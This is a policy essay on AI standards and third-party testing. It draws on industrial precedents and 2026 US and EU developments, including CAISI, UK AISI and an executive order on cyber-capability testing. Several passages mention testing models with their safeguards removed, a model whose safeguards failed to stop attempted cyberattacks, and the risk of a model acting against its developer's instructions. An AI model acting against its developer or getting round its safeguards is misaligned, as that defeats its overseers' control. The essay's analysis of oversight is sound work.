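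A company can satisfy a management standard and still release a dangerous product, as long as it follows its own procedures. For example, the draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, as DIN notes, does not specify what level is acceptable. Two developers could both comply while tolerating very different chances of the same accident. The omission is understandable, since no single number would suit both recruitment software and a power grid. But an auditor using this standard can only check whether a company kept to the limit it chose.

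Management standards are not interchangeable either. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, because the standard and the Act have different aims and different concepts of "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as something that affects an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to other people's health, safety and rights. If a recruitment system unfairly rejects an applicant who never sues, the company may lose nothing, but the Act is meant to prevent that kind of harm to the applicant. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore only limited evidence that a company meets the Act's quality management rules.

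### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Like the boiler code, a consensus standard binds nobody until a contract, an insurer or a government requires it. American agencies usually require a standard through incorporation by reference, which means naming a particular edition of it in a regulation. That edition then binds companies as if its full text were printed in the regulation.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standards instead must explain why to the White House budget office. Under that office's guidance, a consensus body should be open, balance the interests involved, and offer due process and appeals.

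If a regulation names one edition of a standard, revising the standard does not change the law. The federal workplace rule on compressed-air tanks required the 1968 edition of ASME's code for decades, while ASME kept revising the code. This is mostly a nuisance for pressure vessels, but an AI test that isn't updated could become worthless within a year.

Some states have tied their AI laws to standards more loosely. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially follows the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST can in effect change the terms of the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best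 practices" into their safety frameworks, but lets them choose which to use.

The EU has its own mechanism, which it has used for product safety since 1985. A law sets essential requirements in general terms, and the Commission asks the standards bodies for the technical detail. The finished text becomes a harmonised standard, and if the Commission finds that the standard matches the law, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers, which is called presumption of conformity. Companies may use another method, but then they have to show that it is good enough, so most prefer the standard.

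The Commission's check is therefore the main public control over a privately written text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. That last criterion is an awkward fit for a management standard, even though the AI Act explicitly requires a quality management system.

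Legal force also affects how standards bodies earn money. Many of them sell their texts, but in March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). People should be able to read the rules that govern them. But if sales fall, someone else has to pay for the work, and companies with an interest in the result are the most likely to offer.

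### AI standards at the end of 2026

The European effort is the most ambitious, but it is badly late. The table combines dates from the European Parliament's briefing on the law's timetable, *AI Act* (2025), with entries from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
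| June 2025 | Commission extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendment postponing the high-risk rules takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains presumption of conformity |
| 30 May 2027 | Listed publication date for the logging standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing |
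| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The standards bodies missed both deadlines, and by October 2026 they had delivered one harmonised standard. Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement within one of the largest European committees in memory. The AI Act also requires things that no existing international standard covers. JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 more in development, according to a Luxembourg government list from Portail Qualité, but many of these are background reports or standards that carry no presumption of conformity.

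In the end lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to fit the delayed standards. The rules, which cover uses such as hiring, would have applied from 2 August 2026, and the amendment took effect six days earlier. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lists the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Postponement was probably fairer than holding companies to requirements that nobody had explained. But it also means that a slow committee can delay a law, which gives anyone who dislikes the law a reason to hold up the committee's work.

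The new dates leave companies little time. The draft logging standard reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, fifteen months behind schedule. If it comes out on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to approve it, as with EN 18286, companies will have about three months to apply it before the rules start.

None of this specifically covers frontier models. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament briefing.

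The United States has no equivalent programme. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, sets no pass marks, and sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST planned a formal review by 2028, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A government can revise its text quickly, but an election can also lead to changes that, like these, have little to do with whether the text works.

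Two private groups are faster still. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members evaluate models and manage severe risks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The AI Evaluator Forum, formed in 2025, brings together outside organisations that test models. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for such tests, including the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and its freedom to report. The first group consists mainly of developers, who may well prefer norms that are easy to meet, and the second mainly of evaluators, who may prefer norms that call for more evaluation. Neither has the balance of interests that federal guidance expects of a consensus body, so agencies have no reason under the 1995 act to favour their texts. A California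 developer could still try to cite those texts as industry best practice.

Speed is the strongest argument for these groups. Three years and five months passed between the Commission's request and the first standard with legal effect. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before that request, and by August 2025 it had also released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, roughly one major model every seven months. Unlike GPT-4, o1 and its successors reason at length before they answer, and a test procedure from 2023 might not have specified how long to let them reason.

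This helps to explain why a management standard came first, since a duty to keep records and investigate faults applies equally well to next year's model. It would be sensible to put such duties in the text that is slow to revise and leave test questions and settings to a document that a technical body can update every few months. NIST has also tried to shorten the early stages. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts based on public comments, which it gives to standards committees as a starting point. That could save months, but the ballots and legal review would remain.

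### When a competitor interprets the rules

When a standard decides who may sell a product, companies have a reason to capture it, or bend it to serve their own interests. The best-known American case involved ASME's boiler code. In 1971 a small firm called Hydrolevel was selling a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, the danger the Franklin Institute had identified. The device used a time delay, and the firm had just won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller.

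John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for the Hartford insurance company, helped prepare a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to warn customers against Hydrolevel's cutoff, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

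In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that ASME was liable under antitrust law. ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it, but the two men had used its name and apparent authority, and the majority reasoned that liability would push ASME to supervise its volunteers. Safeguards on drafting the code would not have helped Hydrolevel, because the abuse took place in a letter interpreting the existing text. AI standards are general and will need a lot of interpretation, so a committee should not let a developer's employee decide alone whether a rival's safeguard complies.

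The second case involved the National Fire Protection Association, which had standardised fire hoses in 1905 and also publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt without change. In 1980 the association considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, as an alternative to steel. A technical panel approved the proposal, but it also needed a majority of the members present at the annual meeting. Steel companies signed up 230 people to attend and vote against it. One firm, Allied Tube, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Organisers directed the voting by walkie-talkie, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

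The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. They also argued that they were in effect lobbying the governments that adopt the code, and American antitrust law does not punish lobbying. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two because the association was a private body whose members had money at stake and no public accountability. The companies had real safety arguments, mainly about toxic fumes from burning plastic, and could have put them to the panel, but they could not pack the meeting.

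Courts can punish a company for packing a meeting, but they can do much less about a rule that improves safety and also benefits its sponsor. For example, a standard might reasonably require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. This would exclude every developer that lets users download its models, and companies that sell access through their own servers would gain. A committee would have to weigh the evidence for the rule knowing that almost everyone in the room had a stake in the result.

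### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law also limits well-meant cooperation. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

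The claim looks weak if it rests only on public statements. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Asking the government to impose a slowdown is lobbying, which the law protects even when the companies would benefit. The case would be much more serious if the plaintiffs found evidence that the companies had privately agreed to hold back models.

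A safety motive would not make such an arrangement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. A court would treat an agreement among developers to delay their releases in much the same way.

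An agreement on how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack carries less antitrust risk, because each company still decides what to build and when to sell it. Competitors can reduce the risk further by admitting outsiders to the committee, balancing its membership, keeping minutes, allowing appeals and leaving each company free to ignore the result. They should keep prices and release dates out of the discussion, usually with a lawyer present. A 2004 US law also gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work against the harm to competition, and a body that has notified the authorities of its activities pays only actual damages if it loses, instead of the usual triple damages. The law does not extend this protection to the companies that take part, but they can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a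 plan.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is probably right about shared tests and incident reports. A waiver would matter mainly if developers wanted to agree on how fast to develop AI. In that case, a law would be safer than a private pact because it would also bind companies that refused to join.

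## Choosing who does the testing

A good tester understands the product, can report bad news safely, keeps trade and military secrets, and finishes before the result goes out of date, at a cost someone will pay. These qualities are hard to combine because the people who know a product best usually work for its maker, and a tester who keeps everything secret is hard for anyone else to check. American safety regulation has used at least five arrangements for testing, and AI companies and governments are now trying versions of several of them.

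### A private laboratory

In 1893 insurers sent William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to check the wiring of the World's Fair in Chicago. In 1894, backed by two insurers' associations, he opened a laboratory there with about $350 worth of equipment to test electrical products for fire risk. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901 and published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. UL's engineers test samples of a product, and if the samples pass, the maker may put the UL mark on it. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check whether production still matches the samples.

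For decades UL's mark mattered mainly because insurers, shops and city electrical inspectors asked for it. In the 1970s the new federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, named UL and one other laboratory in its rules. A rival laboratory sued, and in 1988 OSHA replaced the two names with a programme that recognises any competent laboratory independent of the makers and employers concerned. UL now competes with other recognised laboratories.

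Private testing costs the government very little, and laboratories can add staff when demand grows. Brundage and colleagues take UL as evidence that companies will pay for voluntary certification if buyers avoid products without it. Few buyers of AI systems ask for similar certification yet, so the pressure would probably have to come first from insurers or large customers.

A private laboratory also depends on what the maker shows it. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a large manufacturer of circuit breakers, disclosed that the firm had obtained UL approvals through deceptive practices. Millions of its breakers, which are supposed to cut the current when a circuit overloads, were already in people's homes. UL had capable engineers and no obvious reason to favour the firm, but the firm still managed to cheat on the tests.

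### The maker's own engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. In 2004 congressional auditors found that outsiders with delegated powers, including engineers, doctors and flight examiners, performed more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification activities. The agency's acting head estimated in 2019 that doing everything in-house would require 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

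The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually. A 2005 rule let it instead authorise a whole unit inside a company, with the company choosing the unit's members. Boeing's unit started work in 2009 and grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

Boeing was then designing the 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing function, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this plan. Boeing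 later raised the largest tail movement that MCAS could command at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general they had not known about the increase.

On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

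The House committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the employees with delegated powers who answered, 39 per cent reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had ample expertise and access for testing, but their careers depended on the company they were checking.

Delegation creates dangerous conflicts of interest, as Brundage and colleagues conclude, but airline travel became extremely safe during decades in which the FAA delegated most of its work, so delegation alone probably doesn't explain what went wrong. The FAA made a more serious mistake by letting the company choose the delegates and losing track of a new system that could push the nose down by itself. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each delegate and prohibited managers from interfering with them. An AI regulator with a staff as small as CAISI's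 would be under strong pressure to delegate in the same way, and would need both protections from the start.

### Self-certification with spot checks

Under a 1966 law, American car makers certify that each car meets federal safety standards, attach a label saying so, and can sell new models without anyone's prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then buys some cars from dealers and has contractors test them. It can order a recall if a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before it goes on sale. The American system is fast and cheap, and because NHTSA buys its samples from dealers, a maker cannot easily prepare a special car for the test.

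Spot checks are much weaker against a fault that no standard describes. In 2004 General Motors began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt with an ignition switch that a heavy key ring or a knock could turn out of position. When this happened, the engine cut out and the airbags stopped working. Standard crash tests did not reveal the problem, presumably because nothing had knocked the key before the impact. In 2007 a NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open, citing four fatal crashes, but colleagues saw no clear pattern and declined. General Motors' engineers had known for years that the switch turned too easily, yet the company did not recall the car until 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

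Most AI developers currently face looser rules than carmakers, because they assess their own models without a common pass mark. But a government can still get models to test in the way NHTSA buys cars from dealers, especially when anyone can download them. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to a letter from a Democratic congressman to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026). Testers don't need the developer's agreement to do this, but the model is already available to everyone else by the time they start.

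### Peer review

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, and the public became angry at the whole American nuclear industry. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends weeks at each plant, checking equipment and watching how people work. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the company's management but not with the public.

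The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strengths and limits of peer review. INPO criticised the plant and its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, for years. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company wrote a recovery plan that concentrated on the control room. In January 1988 INPO's president told the company that the plan would not work because senior management was the problem, and within months the company's chief executive and president had both left. INPO's reviewers understood the company well enough to make a judgement that a regulator would have found hard to make, but their criticism had little effect until the regulator closed the plant.

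Another serious accident at any nuclear plant could have ruined every owner, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers have a similar interest in each other's safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's models, which Brundage and colleagues count as a promising early development. But AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so a peer reviewer would learn things their employer could use. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they worked. Peer review in AI is therefore easier to arrange for incident reporting or security drills than for an unreleased model.

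### Government laboratories for AI

In the fifth arrangement, two government laboratories, UK AISI and CAISI, do the testing themselves. UK AISI belongs to the British science ministry, and CAISI belongs to NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department. They started as "safety" institutes in 2023 and 2024 and later changed their names. Neither can legally require a developer to hand over a model.

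On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios that these continued under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). This brought the number of developers with agreements to five, not including Meta. Desmarais notes in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* that CAISI did not explain what it had changed in the older agreements. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

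The agreements cover testing before release, testing afterwards and joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Otherwise, when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got round the refusal. CAISI can also run tests in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it did not name the models.

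Microsoft's agreements show how the two institutes' work differs. With CAISI, the company is developing shared methods and datasets for attacking AI systems to find unexpected behaviour. With UK AISI, it is studying dangerous capabilities, whether safeguards against them work, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

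Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the two institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. But no law obliges a developer to sign a testing agreement, and CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release.

CAISI has also lost two directors this year. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and NIST's director has filled in since. CAISI's public reports stopped in June. The administration meant this as a pause while it carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

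The pause was partial. CAISI released the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and the centre's NIST web page, titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after its new name, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. Both models are foreign. If CAISI publishes reports only on foreign models, American customers will learn little from it about the models most of them use. Khanna complained that even the reports on Chinese models had stopped covering propaganda and censorship.

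In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics worry that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Both could be right, because a tester with the president's attention can get a developer to listen, but outsiders will find it harder to believe a favourable result.

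### Executive Order 14409

The executive order behind the pause moves part of the testing away from CAISI. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the main role, and its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies only have to consult NIST.

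The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

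The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models. It also covers only cyber capability, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus.

The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models by 3 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives hostile hackers a new target.

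Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to cooperate would surely consider this.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to the NSA's double role. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that nobody outside the agency has the expertise and standing to catch a mistake. NHTSA also writes rules and enforces them, but its standards and test procedures are public, so a car maker that disagrees with a result can repeat the test. A developer that disagrees with the NSA may not know which tasks its model completed.

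Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, work almost entirely for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order does not specify how a company qualifies.

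An extra assessor would need time, and 30 days leaves little to spare. The centres are also less independent of the government than of the developers. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sponsors one of the centres on Liu's list, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre would be a poor choice to check the NSA's work. A centre with another sponsor could still catch technical errors, which is better than having no outside check, but it would do less about a political decision to ignore the result.

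### Private auditors or government testers

Brundage and colleagues make the strongest case for private auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that the technology changes faster than public agencies can adapt. Pay is a large part of the staffing problem. Most American federal specialists could earn at most about $195,000 in 2025, and UK AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers advertise research jobs at well over $300,000, not counting shares. Non-profit testers can't match that either, but a private auditor can raise its salaries without waiting for a legislature.

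Developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so a public laboratory will want to hire from them, but doing so can cause problems for a government. According to Khanna, many people believe the administration removed Burns because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. If a researcher's last job can end a public appointment within a week, good candidates will hesitate to accept one.

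Their other main argument is about power. Brundage and colleagues would rather not make governments the main auditors, because governments will also regulate AI, enforce the rules and use the technology for national security. The executive order makes this a practical problem, because an agency that wants to use a dangerous capability has mixed motives when it decides whether that capability is a cause for concern. Under the order, the NSA, which conducts cyber operations, would examine the most capable hacking models ahead of the companies and hospitals that have to defend against them. A second presidential directive, signed three days later, tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

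Private testers can have conflicts of interest too, regardless of who pays them. Scale AI, which supplies training data and also evaluates models, agreed with CAISI's predecessor to jointly develop tests that Scale would then run for developers. Scale argued that an in-house government testing service would be costly and slow to build and probably could not meet demand. In June 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive. An auditor may lose its independence after it signs a contract, so someone needs the authority to keep checking for conflicts.

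For some risks, a private auditor also lacks the knowledge needed. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, the tester has to know how to build one, and that information is a state secret. Intelligence agencies know which attack methods hostile governments use and which targets they want. Microsoft says only the two institutes and the agencies they work with have this expertise. It is plainly right about weapons and state hackers, though it also benefits from good relations with both governments. Public testers also have no clients to lose. A government can protect them further with fixed terms for directors and a duty to publish at least a summary of each result, neither of which CAISI has.

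Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the work while public authorities set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. This seems right for most of what an audit covers, such as a developer's security, its internal decisions and the accuracy of its claims, because checking these takes a lot of staff time and requires no classified knowledge. The weapons tests should stay with governments. Where the stakes are highest, it would also be worth having two testers with different employers, so that pressure on one does not determine the result.

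The table matches the arrangements to the main types of AI risk on this basis.

| Type of AI risk | Most suitable tester | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Government laboratory | Tests need secret or hazardous knowledge | Political pressure and secrecy |
| Help with cyberattacks | Government laboratory, with a private tester repeating the unclassified part | Both have expertise, and methods change quickly | The government may want the capability for itself |
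| A model that acts against its developer's instructions | Private auditor with access to training records and internal use | Needs long study and comparison between developers | Depends on how candid the developer is |
| Theft of a model | Private security testers, with government advice on foreign spies | A large security-testing industry already exists | Cannot fully imitate a determined state |
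| Poor safety management inside a developer | Private auditor, with peer review of incidents | Peers recognise bad habits that documents hide | Competitors may hold back or misuse information |
| Errors in frequent minor updates | Developer's own staff, with outside spot checks | Too many changes for outsiders to test each one | Commercial pressure on the staff |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | Government or private spot checks | Testers need no permission | The model is already public |

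## Paying the testers without biasing them

When a company chooses and pays its own examiner, an examiner who writes a harsh report can lose the next contract. Both sides know this, so the examiner is under pressure to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. Most third-party audits of algorithms work this way, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026).

Testers may be biased without noticing it. In 2002 the business school professor Max Bazerman and two co-authors argued that even honest accountants cannot stay impartial once they become closely involved with a client, because they start to interpret unclear evidence as the client would. AI evaluators also have to make many judgement calls, such as how long to try to get a model to do something dangerous before concluding that it can't.

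The best-known case is the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. A partner who refused to sign Enron's accounts would have put $52 million a year at risk. Andersen let Enron keep large debts off its books. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a regulator to inspect their work. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress declined to make them change auditors regularly, as three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked.

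Having more testers to choose from can make bias worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Drivers choose where to take the test, and they want to pass. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer after failing the car. The state limited what facilities could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways left to compete. The study was observational, and facilities with more competitors may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if drivers choose facilities that are likely to pass them.

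This is a warning for AI, where Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly. They also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Those terms should probably be in place before the number of auditors grows.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid a certified private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution control board. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, a firm had to give up a client after three years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory,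 the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

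1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
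4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could measure how much auditors lied under the old system.

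Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, they reported 93 per cent of factories as compliant, while the colleges found that only 41 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracted less attention than a very low reading.

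Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, a modest but useful reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in waste water. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest one per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up. They risked the heaviest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in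 more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package because they had too few factories to test each separately. Their results hint that paying auditors for accuracy and back-checking their work each helped. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at factories under the old system. The changes also seem to depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and file the same false report, and checks achieve less if a factory can still pick an auditor known for leniency.

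The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

The Gujarat system was easier to reform than AI testing would be. A college could return to the same chimney with the same instruments, and the law set pollution limits. The 42 audit firms working in the first year did much the same job, so a lottery could assign any of them to any factory. Frontier AI has few qualified evaluators, who specialise in different risks and need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need this kind of time to get started.

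An AI evaluator can also mislead without reporting any false numbers, by choosing an easy test, giving up early or leaving a finding out of the summary. A second body that only reran the same test would miss all of this. To catch it, that body would have to design its own test of the same question, which costs more and makes disagreements harder to interpret.

### How large the penalty has to be

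The value of a back-check depends on what happens to a tester who fails it. Let *g* be the tester's gain from a false report, including saved costs and future business. Let *q* be the probability that a back-check exposes the report, and *L* the tester's loss if it does. A false report then changes the tester's expected income by *g* − *qL*. Telling the truth pays better when that amount is negative, so the condition for honesty is:

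*qL* > *g*, or equivalently *L* > *g*/*q*

At the Gujarat checking rate, the chance of exposing a false report, *q*, is 0.2 if every check exposes one, so the auditor's loss if caught, *L*, must be more than five times the gain from lying, *g*. The researchers estimated that an auditor who invented a factory's readings saved about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs. The loss therefore had to exceed 130,000 rupees, or almost three times the fee for the audit. Withholding that fee would not have been enough, but barring the auditor from further work might have been. The experiment did not set that penalty, although auditors may have feared losing future work.

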